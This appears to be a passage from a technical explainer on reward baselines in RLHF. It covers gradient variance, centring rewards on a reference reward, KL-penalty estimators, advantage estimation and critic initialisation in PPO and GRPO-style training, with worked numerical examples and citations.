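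Length can have the opposite effect. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) assumes that token gradients are roughly orthogonal and similar in size, so a response's squared gradient norm grows with its length and b\* becomes the length-weighted average reward. If the reward model favours long responses, b\* is above the current mean reward, and an old, lower baseline gives noisier gradients than an up-to-date one.

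A large improvement in reward can also outweigh any correlation. Suppose the squared gradients are all about equal, the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the policy's mean reward has risen by 3 since RL began. Subtracting the current mean would leave a variance of 1, while subtracting the stored baseline adds 3² = 9, so the gradient's variance is about ten times as large.

In the set of Reddit summaries quoted earlier, the PPO policy's summary scored 2.87 and the SFT model's scored −3.42. If those scores were typical of the two policies, the SFT score would be 6.29 points from the current policy's mean reward, and zero would be 2.87 points from it. Late in training, subtracting the SFT score would then add nearly five times as much excess noise as subtracting nothing, at least in a policy gradient without a critic. Subtracting nothing adds less noise here because the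 team had already centred the reward on human summaries.

Using b\* itself requires the gradient norm of every response. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system for language models, calls this generally impractical. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a way to do it with little overhead. During the backward pass, the program keeps one sum of the gradients weighted by reward and another of the unweighted gradients. Because every response shares the same baseline, the program can compute b\* at the end and subtract b\* times the second sum from the first.

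Li and colleagues estimate a separate baseline for each token position from the output probabilities. On reasoning tasks, their method matched the performance of groups of 32 responses per prompt with only 4. The difference between the mean reward and the baseline that minimizes gradient noise can apparently matter in practice, though these tasks reward correct answers rather than use a reward model trained on preferences.

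### The cost of estimating the reference reward

So far we have assumed that the initial policy's mean reward is known. A real run estimates it by averaging k sampled scores, which adds noise.

When RL begins, the current policy is the initial policy, so the scored response and the k reference samples come from the same distribution. Call the variance of its rewards on one prompt v. The response's own score has variance v and the reference average has variance v/k. The samples are independent, so the variances add, and the centred reward has variance

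v + v/k = (1 + 1/k) · v.

One reference sample doubles the variance within a prompt, four add 25%, and sixteen add about 6%.

With one constant baseline for the whole dataset, the variance of the rewards in a batch is the variance within prompts, v, plus the variance of the prompts' mean scores. Centring each prompt with k reference samples removes the variance between prompts but adds v/k, so it reduces the total only if the variance between prompts exceeds v/k. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2 within each prompt, a single reference sample reduces the total when the prompts' means have a standard deviation above 2, and four samples lower that threshold to 1. If the reward model's offsets between prompts are small, one reference sample per prompt can make the rewards noisier.

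On the two-response prompt, where the offset is large, even one reference sample removes nearly all the noise. Half the time, the reference and the scored response have the same score, so the weight and the gradient are zero. Otherwise, the weight is 1 or −1, and the gradient is 0.5 either way. The average gradient is still 0.25, but its variance is 0.0625, compared with 27.56 when nothing is subtracted.

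A stored estimate has the same error every time training returns to the prompt. If the one reference sample scored 11, the baseline for that prompt is 11 for the rest of the run, and the policy learns only when it samples the worse response. If the sample scored 10, the policy learns only when it samples the better one. At p = 0.9, the gradient variance is 0.0729 with a baseline of 11 and 0.0009 with a baseline of 10, so a single draw before training can make the variance for that prompt 81 times as high.

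The repeated error does not bias the gradient, because it multiplies a fresh ∇ log π at each visit, and that averages to zero. For a fixed policy, drawing new reference samples at every visit would produce the same noise on average across prompts. New samples would spread that noise evenly, whereas stored samples leave some prompts noisier than others throughout the run.

A stored reference and a fresh group average therefore have different weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues analyse a similar choice between two baselines. The average of G current responses has an error variance that falls as 1/G, while a frozen model's advance prediction has no sampling noise but may be systematically wrong. They show that the gradient's variance is at most its value under the true mean, plus the baseline's mean squared error times E[n], plus a penalty proportional to the baseline's bias. This bound treats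 all bias as harmful, but under the exact formula some bias can help, which is why the outdated 10.5 outperformed the true mean of 10.9.

The initial policy's stored mean reward resembles the frozen prediction, and its error grows as the policy improves. Suppose the stored mean comes from 8 samples, and the alternative is the average reward of 4 other responses from the current policy. If v is the variance of the rewards, the stored mean estimates the current mean with an expected squared error of v/8 plus the square of the improvement in mean reward, compared with v/4 for the fresh average. The stored mean is more accurate until the mean reward has risen by about 0.35 standard deviations, which may happen early in training.

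*Shrinking the Variance* (2025) measured how much a better baseline estimate reduces gradient error in Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. The study generated 256 responses to each of 128 mathematics questions, used the full set to closely approximate the true gradient, and compared gradients from small batches with it. A shrinkage baseline, which pulls a noisy average towards a steadier value, reduced the squared error by 12.5% with 2 responses per question, 8.6% with 4 and 5.7% with 8. The gain fell with more responses, as expected from the 1/k term. All these gains are small compared with the effect of removing a ten-point offset.

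### Batch size and learning rate

Averaging over N independent responses divides the variance by N, so the value of a good baseline depends on the batch. A standard result in optimisation theory makes the connection to learning. Chung and colleagues restate it before showing that baselines with equal variance can still lead to different outcomes, a point that *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) develops further. For a step of size α on an objective whose curvature is at most L, the expected improvement is at least

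(α − Lα²/2) · ‖expected gradient‖² − (Lα²/2) · variance.

Variance reduces progress in proportion to α², so noise limits the safe step size. For the two-response prompt at the start of training, with one response per update and no baseline, the largest step that guarantees improvement is about 440 times smaller than with the baseline of 10.5. With 512 responses per update, still without a baseline, the variance falls to 0.054 and the largest safe step is a little over half the noise-free value. Subtracting the baseline could therefore keep a run with small batches from failing, yet have an effect that is hard to detect in a run with large batches.

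Korbak and colleagues observed this dependence in language models in 2022. They trained the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to use the word "amazing", with batches of between 256 and 2,048 texts. At a batch size of 256, the version with a baseline needed 1 million samples before half its texts contained the word, and the version without one never reached that point. With batches of 2,048, the version with a baseline needed 4 million samples, so the lower noise allowed smaller and more frequent updates. Their algorithm matches a target distribution instead of maximising a learned reward, and its baseline is that distribution's normalising constant, which does not go out of date as the policy changes. The experiment supports the idea that reducing noise improves training, but it did not test the initial policy's reward as the baseline.

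## How the subtraction interacts with the KL penalty and advantage estimation

The results on gradient noise assume one weight per response. PPO computes a separate weight for each token, after combining the reward with the KL penalty and the critic's predictions. A constant that is harmless when applied to whole responses can affect training once PPO spreads it over tokens.

### The penalised return as a measure of improvement

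Call a response's reward minus β times its log ratio the *penalised return*. Its average over a policy's responses to prompt x is the RL objective for that prompt:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The initial policy has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so J(π₀) is simply its mean reward, r̄₀(x). If we subtract r̄₀(x) from every reward, the average penalised return becomes

J(π) − J(π₀) = (E[r(x, y)] − r̄₀(x)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

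At the first step the policy is still π₀, so the average penalised return after subtraction is zero, though individual responses score above or below it. From then on, the average measures how much the policy has improved on π₀, after the KL penalty. If the policy's mean score on a prompt has risen by 1.2 points, the KL divergence is 10 and β is 0.05, then the penalty is 0.5 and the average is 0.7. A negative average would mean that the policy does worse on the objective than before training. Without the subtraction, the same improvement would appear as 10.7 on a prompt with an offset of 10 and as 0.7 on a prompt with an offset of 0.

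When the baseline is a mean estimated from a few stored samples, the average centred reward at the start of training is slightly off zero for each prompt, but the errors largely cancel over many prompts. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds on the zero starting point by passing the centred reward through a function that is steepest at zero, so that the policy learns fastest at the beginning.

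### Reward scale against β

The formula for the optimal policy shows what β trades off. Taking the log of the ratio between two responses' probabilities gives

log[π\*(y₁ | x) / π\*(y₂ | x)] = log[π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β.

A reference reward still cancels, but multiplying the reward by s has the same effect as dividing β by s. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy picks the better one 88% of the time. Halving the rewards lowers this to 73%, and doubling them raises it to 98%.

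As with Llama 2's whitening, rescaling the reward changes the relative weight of the KL penalty unless β is adjusted to match. This matters when interpreting results on contrastive rewards, which can involve rescaling as well as subtraction. If the reward is divided by a running standard deviation, the effective penalty also drifts during training. For example, if the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, the effective coefficient on the original reward scale falls from 2β to β, even though β itself is unchanged.

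Teams usually tune the balance between the reward and the KL penalty through β. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325 for runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models. These runs benefited from a weaker penalty, while runs with smaller reward models did not. Multiplying the larger models' rewards by about 1.54 and keeping β at 0.05 would have given the same optimal policy as lowering β, but subtracting a reference reward could not have done so, whichever reference was chosen.

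### A penalty in the reward or in the loss

In the PPO recipe of Ouyang and colleagues, the KL penalty is part of the reward. GRPO popularised leaving the reward alone and adding a KL term directly to the loss. Automatic differentiation treats these penalties differently. A penalty in the reward is a number that weights ∇ log π, whereas for a penalty in the loss, the program differentiates the penalty formula itself on the responses it has already sampled.

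Programs estimate the KL divergence from samples, and there are three common estimators. With ρ = π₀ / π for a token, they are

K1 = −log ρ, K2 = ½ (log ρ)², K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

K1 is the log ratio used so far. Both K1 and K3 average to the true KL divergence when the samples come from the current policy. K3 is popular because it is less noisy.

An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) derives the expected gradient for K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss, and only K1 in the reward gives the gradient of the intended penalty. Differentiating K1 in the loss on a fixed sample gives ∇ log π, because π₀ does not depend on the parameters being trained. This gradient averages to zero, so the term does not restrain the policy.

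That failure is relevant to baselines because adding β · K1 to the loss changes a token's weight from its advantage A to A − β, provided the program weights tokens the same way in both parts of the loss. Subtracting the constant β from every advantage would do the same. Shah and colleagues therefore unintentionally tested a useless constant baseline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1, a group baseline from five responses, and β between 0.05 and 1. In theory, these runs should behave like training without a penalty, and some did. Others became unstable, including Qwen at β = 1 and Llama at every value except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term adds variance, but if that were the whole explanation, the results should follow β more closely than they did. The results still show that training can fail when the loss includes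 a term whose expected gradient is zero.

Putting K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β tested. Putting K3 in the loss, as GRPO does, gave stable training despite the biased gradient, but the final models were worse than those trained with K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, the Qwen models trained with K1 in the reward scored higher by a relative average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the differences were 16% and 4%. These rewards came from an answer checker, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a learned reward model, but the gradient results do not depend on the source of the reward.

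The penalty can stay in the loss if it uses K2, whose gradient is the log ratio times ∇ log π, the same as the gradient from K1 in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that this gradient is unbiased when the samples come from the current policy and biased when they come from an older one. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses K2 for the same reason in a variant that samples several responses per prompt. However, applying K2 to each token separately ignores the token's effect on the penalties of later tokens, which a penalty in the reward can account for.

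On the first update the KL penalty is zero, so whether it is in the reward or the loss makes no difference to a centred reward. On later updates, the critic has to predict the improvement over the initial policy minus the penalty if the penalty is in the reward, and only the improvement if it is in the loss.

Where the KL penalty is placed also determines whether dividing the advantages by their standard deviation σ changes the penalty's strength relative to the reward. If the penalty is in the reward, the division shrinks both together. If it is in the loss, σ divides only the reward, and the effective coefficient becomes σβ. GRPO uses a separate σ for each prompt. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.14 at p = 0.02. Relative to its reward, a prompt that the policy solves 2% of the time therefore gets less than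 a third of the KL penalty of one it solves half the time. Subtracting a reference reward doesn't change σ, so it cannot correct this.

### The best attainable value under the penalty

The mean reward r̄₀(x) is the value of the objective before training. There is also a closed formula for its value at the end, if training could reach the optimum. For any policy, the objective on one prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*), as the derivation of the optimal policy showed. The second term vanishes when π is π\*, so the best attainable value is β log Z(x). Since Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial policy's responses, this is

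V\*(x) = β · ln E[exp(r(x, y)/β)], with y drawn from π₀.

We call V\* the *optimal soft value*. It describes the fully trained policy, but its expectation uses only samples from the initial one, so we can estimate it before RL begins from the same stored scores that give r̄₀(x). *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this in its algorithm A\*-PO, which subtracts V\* from the reward.

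When β is large, r/β is small and the exponential is nearly a straight line. Expanding to second order gives

V\*(x) ≈ r̄₀(x) + Var(r) / (2β),

and as β grows the second term disappears. A very heavy penalty keeps the policy where it started, so the best attainable value is the initial one.

When β is small, the highest reward dominates the average. Let m be the highest reward and q the initial policy's probability of earning it. Factoring out exp(m/β) gives

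V\*(x) = m + β · ln E[exp((r − m)/β)].

The expectation is at least q and at most 1, so V\* lies between m + β ln q and m. As β shrinks, V\* approaches m. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) gives the two limits of the version computed from samples as the average and the highest of the sampled scores.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the initial policy is right 20% of the time, then V\* = β · ln(0.8 + 0.2 · exp(1/β)).

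| β | V\* | Success rate of the optimal policy | KL penalty at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.217 | 23% | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.295 | 40% | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.412 | 65% | 0.237 |
| 0.05 | 0.920 | nearly 100% | 0.080 |

The mean reference reward is 0.2 in every row. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy more than triples the success rate, but the average centred return can rise only from 0 to 0.21 because the KL penalty offsets more than half of the gain in reward.

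V\* has a property as a baseline that the mean reward lacks. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives

r(x, y) − β log(π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = V\*(x)

for every response. At β = 0.5, a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.588, while a wrong answer has a reward of 0 and a negative penalty of −0.412, because it has become less likely. Both come to 0.412. Subtracting V\* would give every response a weight of zero at the optimum, and the policy would stop moving. Subtracting the mean reference reward would give every response a weight of 0.212, which has no average effect but keeps adding noise. At the first step the comparison goes the other way, because the mean reference reward centres the returns on zero, whereas V\* centres them on −0.212.

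Subtracting either quantity removes a constant offset in a prompt's rewards. Adding c to every reward multiplies the exponentials in V\* by exp(c/β), and the logarithm turns this back into an added c. The average of sampled rewards is an unbiased estimate, but the logarithm of a sample average is biased low, as Brantley and colleagues acknowledge. With eight samples, a success rate of 0.2 and β = 0.5, the estimate of V\* averages 0.37, below the true value of 0.41, and in 17% of cases all eight samples are wrong and the estimate is 0. With a single sample, the logarithm undoes the exponential, so the estimate is that sample's reward for any β.

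For rewards from a preference model, common KL penalties put V\* close to its small-β limit. In the earlier example, four samples on prompt A scored 9, 10, 10 and 11. At β = 0.05, their estimated V\* is 10.93, almost the best score, while their mean is 10. Subtracting V\* instead of the mean would therefore raise the baseline on this prompt by about a point.

### A constant offset, token by token

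PPO usually computes its advantages by *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE). The method starts from the critic's prediction V(sₜ) of the reward still to come, where sₜ is the prompt plus the response so far. For each token it computes an error,

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is positive if things turned out better than the critic predicted one token earlier. The advantage adds up this error and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

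Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …, up to the last token.

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic rather than on the reward received. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each token has its own KL penalty and the reward model's score is given only at the end of the response.

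Suppose the critic starts by predicting zero everywhere, and every response's score includes an offset c. The offset enters only the last token's error. A token d steps before the end receives (γλ)ᵈ · c. With γ = 1, this gives:

| Steps from the end, d | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | c | c |
| 20 | 0.36c | 0.82c | c |
| 50 | 0.08c | 0.61c | c |
| 100 | 0.006c | 0.37c | c |

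The last token's advantage contains the whole offset in every column. *TPPO* (2026) states more generally that the terminal advantage is the reward minus the critic's prediction at any λ, and that a smaller λ weakens the signal reaching distant tokens.

A baseline has no effect on the expected gradient only if it does not depend on what the policy chose. With λ below 1, the offset does depend on that choice, because d depends on when the response ends. For example, a policy might choose between ending the response and writing 20 more tokens, with both versions equally good. If the offset is 10, stopping gets a weight of 10 and continuing gets 3.6, so the expected update raises the probability of stopping. The longer response would need to be about 18 points better for the two weights to be equal. A negative offset favours late endings instead.

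Centring the reward removes this pressure at the start. If the longer response is 1 point better than average, continuing now gets a weight of 0.36, which is small but correctly positive. The stored reference reward stays fixed as the policy improves, so an improvement of 3 points acts like an offset of 3. This offset grows gradually, which gives the critic time to learn it.

When γ = 1, a critic that predicts c at every token removes the offset completely. Predictions at neighbouring tokens cancel each other, and at the last token the prediction cancels the offset in the reward. The early-ending effect lasts only until the critic has learned the offset, so it can only do damage before then.

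*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about the average PPO loss. With γ = 1 and λ below 1, positive terminal rewards favour shorter responses and negative ones favour longer responses. The proof assumes that the reward minus the critic's last prediction has the same sign as the reward. This holds while the critic's predictions are near zero but can fail once the critic has learned the typical reward.

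Their experiment tested an almost pure offset by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four problems it never solved, so every response earned exactly −0.5. The reward carried no information about quality, yet response length changed during training, and the loss fell as responses grew longer. This fits the prediction for a negative offset, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Their loss averages over a response's tokens, so a longer response can have a smaller loss simply because its length is in the denominator, and PPO does not differentiate through that length.

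At γ = λ = 1, every token gets the full offset wherever the response ends, so the offset is a proper baseline again and only adds noise. This is because, as *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) shows, the sum of temporal-difference errors reduces to the final reward minus V(sₜ), and V(sₜ) depends only on text already written. If the training code also divides each response's loss by its length T, as in the version Fatemi and colleagues analyse, the offset's weight on each token becomes c/T, which depends on where the response ends.

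Setting λ to 1 adds noise, and Qi and colleagues found that it slowed training compared with λ = 0.99. As a compromise, they set λ = 1 − 1/(αL) for a response of L tokens. The first token then receives about exp(−1/α) of the last error, or 8% at α = 0.4, regardless of response length. With a fixed λ of 0.95, an offset's effect on the first token is more than 60 times as strong in a 20-token response as in a 100-token response. The adaptive rule removes most of that difference.

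### When the discount makes the offset permanent

The critic can correct errors in its value estimates, but when γ is below 1, a constant reward offset c changes the objective that PPO maximises. Even a perfect critic would not remove that effect. Stopping now earns r + c, where r is the reward without the offset, while stopping d tokens later earns γᵈ(r + c). Fu and colleagues use γ = 0.999, at which an offset of 10 is worth only 6.1 if the response runs 500 tokens longer. The longer response would have to be more than 6 points better to make up for it. Discounting does not change a centred reward of zero.

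The rule that plain subtraction leaves the objective unchanged assumes that the final reward counts in full wherever the response ends. Discounting with γ below 1 breaks that assumption. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that language-model training commonly sets γ to 1 so as not to penalise long completions. This is right for positive rewards, but when the reward is negative, discounting favours long completions because a later penalty counts for less.

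The KL penalty also affects response length. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), which used PPO with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, notes that the expected penalty is non-negative at each token, so longer responses accumulate more of it. It adds a length reward to compensate. For example, if each token contributed an average KL of 0.02 and β were 0.05, 500 extra tokens would lower the total reward by 0.5 points. The penalty is zero at the first update and grows as the policy moves away from the initial one. At γ = 1, the offset's effect is instead largest at the start and fades as the critic improves. If responses get shorter late in training, the penalty is therefore a more likely cause than the offset.

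### The critic's starting point

Everything in the last example followed from the critic starting at zero. A centred reward suits such a critic because the average return from every prompt is also zero at the start of training. The critic still has to learn how the values of partial responses differ from zero, but it does not have to learn each prompt's typical score.

Many recipes, including those of Fu and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, initialise the critic from the reward model. This can help with raw rewards, because the copied network may already reproduce much of the prompt offset. It may also fail to, because the reward model is trained only on its output at the end of a text. In the summary for which Huang and colleagues printed token-by-token scores, a copied critic would start several points below the score it should predict at most tokens.

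Subtracting the reference reward can make a critic copied from the reward model less accurate. Suppose the reward model gives a prompt an offset of 10 and the critic inherits it. After the reference reward of 10 is subtracted, the returns average 0 but the critic still predicts 10. The last token's TD error then includes an offset of −10 that would be absent without the subtraction. Until the critic unlearns its starting values, the policy has an incentive to delay ending the response.

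This problem has simple fixes. The program could subtract the same reference reward from the critic's output, set the critic's final layer to zero, or train the critic for a while before updating the policy. Subtracting a single constant for the whole dataset is even easier to handle. Huang and colleagues built that constant into the reward model as a bias, so any critic that copies the reward model's weights, including the bias, will start on the right scale.

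How long a mismatch lasts depends on how fast the critic learns. Fu and colleagues give the critic a learning rate about 17 times the policy's, and Qi and colleagues use a ratio of 10. In their larger experiments, Qi and colleagues also warm up the critic for 15 iterations, though they saw no benefit from this on a small dataset. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) initialized its critics from reward models with very different output ranges and found PPO quite robust to the variation. This finding concerns complete recipes, and the study did not vary the offset alone, but it suggests that a critic can often adjust without a separate reference reward.

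Errors that remain in the critic do more harm when λ is below 1, because the advantage then includes the critic's later predictions. Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so that they could attribute any failure to the algorithm. With a modified form of PPO's clipping, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at 0.99. The critic was predicting values outside 0 to 1, the range of possible rewards, and restricting it to that range restored stability. A reward model with arbitrary offsets has no such natural range. Subtracting a reference reward would bring the scores for different prompts closer together, but it would not create one.

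### Normalising advantages across the batch

Many PPO implementations normalize advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation before updating the policy. At λ = 1, this removes an offset that is the same for every prompt, but at λ = 0.95 it leaves most of the offset's pattern in place.

In a batch of 100-token responses with a critic at zero and an offset c in every reward, the offset adds an average of about 0.20c to each token's advantage. Subtracting this average leaves 0.80c at the last token and −0.19c at the first, with positive advantages on the last 32 tokens. If c is much larger than the real differences between responses, dividing by the standard deviation then gives the last token an advantage of about 3.2, whether c is 10 or 100. The division also shrinks the real differences. With c = 10, a response that is 1 point better than another gains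 only about 0.4 at its last token.

Qi and colleagues object to normalising advantages for other reasons. As a policy approaches the optimum, its advantages and updates should shrink towards zero, but dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies the remaining noise. Subtracting the mean can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one. When they removed the normalisation, the model reached a similar training reward and did better on held-out competition problems. Their rewards were 0 or 1, so the comparison tests normalisation itself and provides little evidence about prompt offsets.

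### Exact cancellation in algorithms without a critic

A group average cancels any constant c(x) that a program adds to every reward for prompt x, as shown earlier for a stored reference reward. Hu and colleagues set out the advantage formulas for RLOO, GRPO and ReMax side by side, and c(x) cancels exactly in all three. In RLOO, the average of the other responses' rewards rises by c(x), just as the scored reward does. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which does not change when all the scores move together. ReMax subtracts the score of one extra response, which the current policy writes by choosing the most probable token at each step. Both scores contain c(x):

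(r(x, y) + c) − (r(x, ŷ) + c) = r(x, y) − r(x, ŷ).

The cancellation holds for every batch, not just on average. Apart from rounding, a GRPO run that subtracts the initial policy's mean reward makes exactly the same updates as one that doesn't. If two such runs produce different results, something else must differ between them.

In RLOO and ReMax, multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the advantages by 10, which increases the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. GRPO divides this factor out when it standardises rewards. If the KL penalty is in the loss, a GRPO run is therefore essentially unchanged, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, and β sets the penalty's weight relative to the standardised rewards.

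The basic version of REINFORCE++ is different, because it samples one response per prompt and normalises across the whole batch. If prompt i has the offset cᵢ and c̄ is the average offset in the batch, subtracting the batch mean gives

(rᵢ + cᵢ) − (r̄ + c̄) = (rᵢ − r̄) + (cᵢ − c̄).

Normalising advantages across a batch removes a constant shared by all prompts, but not the differences between prompts. In the earlier example, prompt A had an offset of 10 and prompt B an offset of 0. Suppose the batch contains the worse response to A, which scored 9, and the better response to B, which scored 1. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 4, so the normalised advantages are +1 and −1, and the update encourages the worse response to A and discourages the better response to B. Subtracting the initial policy's mean reward for each prompt before normalising changes the scores to −1 and 1, which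 reverses the signs of the normalised advantages.

Those reversals average out over many visits, since each response to A receives the same unwanted push. The effect on the standard deviation does not average out, because offsets between prompts inflate it and normalising then shrinks every real difference in the batch. Hu and colleagues also describe a variant that subtracts the group mean before normalising across the batch, which removes the offset before it can affect the batch mean or standard deviation.

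Hu and colleagues tested the one-response version with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs, which is the setting where prompt offsets could matter. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the one-response version scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, compared with 46.8 for GRPO, 45.1 for ReMax and 44.6 for RLOO. It was level with the best even though it is the only one of the four that does not remove differences in prompt offsets. Either this reward model's offsets were modest or the batches were large enough to average out the noise. However, the algorithms differ in more than their baselines, so adding a reference reward to the one-response version would have been a more direct test.

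## How a baseline can change learning with few or outdated samples

A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but training follows sampled gradients, and each update changes what the policy samples next. Two runs can therefore reach different policies after a few unrepresentative samples, even if their expected gradients are the same at every policy.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses that score 11 and 10, and the step size is 0.2. With no baseline, sampling the better response once raises its probability to 75%, but sampling the worse one once raises that response's probability to 73%. With a baseline of 12, both responses score below the baseline, so whichever one the policy samples becomes less likely. With a baseline of 10.5, sampling either response raises the better one's probability to 51%. In all three cases, the better response's logit rises by 0.05 on average.

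### Committing to what the policy has sampled

Chung and colleagues separated this effect from gradient noise using bandits, which are decision problems with a few options and a reward for each. They compared two baselines with equal gradient noise, one ½ above and one ½ below b\*, the baseline with the least noise. They ran training 15 times with each baseline on a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best option 0.6% of the time and the worst 88% of the time.

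With the lower baseline, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the option worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run reached the best option, though convergence could be slower. Chung and colleagues call the first pattern *committal* and the second *non-committal*. A low baseline makes most weights positive, so the policy tends to repeat what it has just done, good or bad. When the baseline is high, most weights are negative, which makes recent actions less likely and leads the policy to try others.

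Some runs with b\* also settled on the second-best option. This can happen when b\* is lower than that option's reward, because every draw of the option then reinforces it. For this bandit, Chung and colleagues prove that b\* leads to a suboptimal policy with positive probability, while a noisier baseline reaches the optimum with probability 1. The current policy's mean reward also led to the optimum in their runs. Once training has made good actions likely, this baseline tends to be higher than b\*, and therefore more cautious.

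These experiments used *natural policy gradient*, a variant that in this setting divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. On a bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the worse option, with more failures at larger step sizes. The team also proved that policies on this bandit still converge to the better option if the baseline differs from b\* by less than 1, the full gap between the two rewards.

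### The committal rate

The *committal rate* κ measures how quickly an algorithm would commit to an action if it sampled that action at every step. It is the largest exponent for which the combined probability of all other actions falls at least as fast as 1/t^κ, where t is the number of draws. The chance of drawing the same action forever is then roughly the product of (1 − 1/t^κ) over all later steps, which is positive if κ is above 1 and zero if κ is 1 or less. A rate above 1 on a bad action therefore means that the policy may never try another action again.

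Without a baseline, natural policy gradient raises a dominant action's logit by nearly the same amount each time that action is drawn, so the probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, t. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* restates an earlier proof that, with positive rewards, this method can fail to find the best action. Subtracting the current policy's mean reward slows the loss of probability. As one action takes over, the mean approaches that action's own reward, so the updates to its logit shrink towards zero and the other actions lose probability no faster than about 1/t.

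The paper proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best policy with probability 1, and that its expected shortfall in reward after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The gradient's variance is unbounded with or without the baseline, so noise reduction cannot explain the result. The paper attributes it to less aggressive updates. For noisy rewards, the proof uses a step size that depends on the true mean rewards, which are unknown in a real run. If each action always earns the same reward, as when a fixed reward model scores a response, no update lowers the expected reward at any constant step size.

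Ordinary policy gradient is less prone to permanent failure. It multiplies a dominant action's weight by the small probability left for the alternatives, so even a constant positive weight gives a committal rate of about 1. Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for it on the two-option problem, but their experiments showed similar committal behaviour on other bandits. A policy that will eventually recover may still need far more training than is practical.

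### A stored reference reward falls behind

None of these results involve language models, so applying them to RLHF is an inference. If training succeeds, the current policy's mean reward rises above the stored reference reward, which then acts as a low baseline.

Suppose a prompt has an excellent response that scores 13, a decent one that scores 11 and a poor one that scores 8. The initial policy produces them with probabilities of 2%, 48% and 50%, for a mean reward of 9.54. Training then shifts most of the poor response's probability to the decent one, so the probabilities become 2%, 96% and 2%, and the mean reward rises to 10.98. The table shows how sampling each response would change the excellent response's logit, per unit of step size.

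| Sampled response | Probability | Stored baseline, 9.54 | Current mean, 10.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2% | +3.39 | +1.98 |
| Decent | 96% | −0.029 | −0.0004 |
| Poor | 2% | +0.031 | +0.060 |
| Average | | +0.040 | +0.040 |

With the stored baseline, nearly every draw makes the excellent response slightly less likely, and a rare, large correction must offset these decreases. The policy has a 13% chance of drawing 100 responses without an excellent one. At these probabilities, such a run would lower the excellent response's logit by about 2.8 times the step size with the stored baseline, but raise it slightly with the current mean.

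Omitting the baseline would be worse here, because the decent response would have a weight of 11 instead of 1.46, and each draw of it would push the excellent one down about seven times as hard. But if the reward model scored every response to this prompt 20 points lower, all the raw scores would be negative and the policy would learn to avoid whatever it sampled. Subtracting the initial mean would then make the policy commit more to the responses it samples. In both cases, the subtraction replaces a tendency set by the reward model's arbitrary offset with one that starts near neutral and grows as the policy improves.

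Several features of language-model training should weaken the effect. Large batches make long runs of unlucky samples rarer, and a PPO critic can learn the improvement that the stored reward misses. Group baselines cancel the stored reward. The risk is greatest for a policy gradient with no critic, small batches and a fixed stored reward.

### What a baseline does to stale samples

Training often uses samples from an older policy μ, because PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch and asynchronous systems generate responses while the current policy π is still changing. Without a correction for this mismatch, a baseline b adds −b · E[∇ log π(y | x)] to the expected gradient. The expectation is over responses from μ, so this term is generally no longer zero.

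The KL divergence shows what the extra term does. For one prompt,

KL(μ ‖ π) = Σ μ(y) log μ(y) − Σ μ(y) log π(y).

Only the second sum depends on the parameters being trained, so the gradient of the divergence is −E[∇ log π]. The baseline therefore contributes b · ∇KL(μ ‖ π). A positive baseline pushes the policy away from the one that produced the samples, and a negative baseline pulls it closer. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is at its minimum, so the term is zero.

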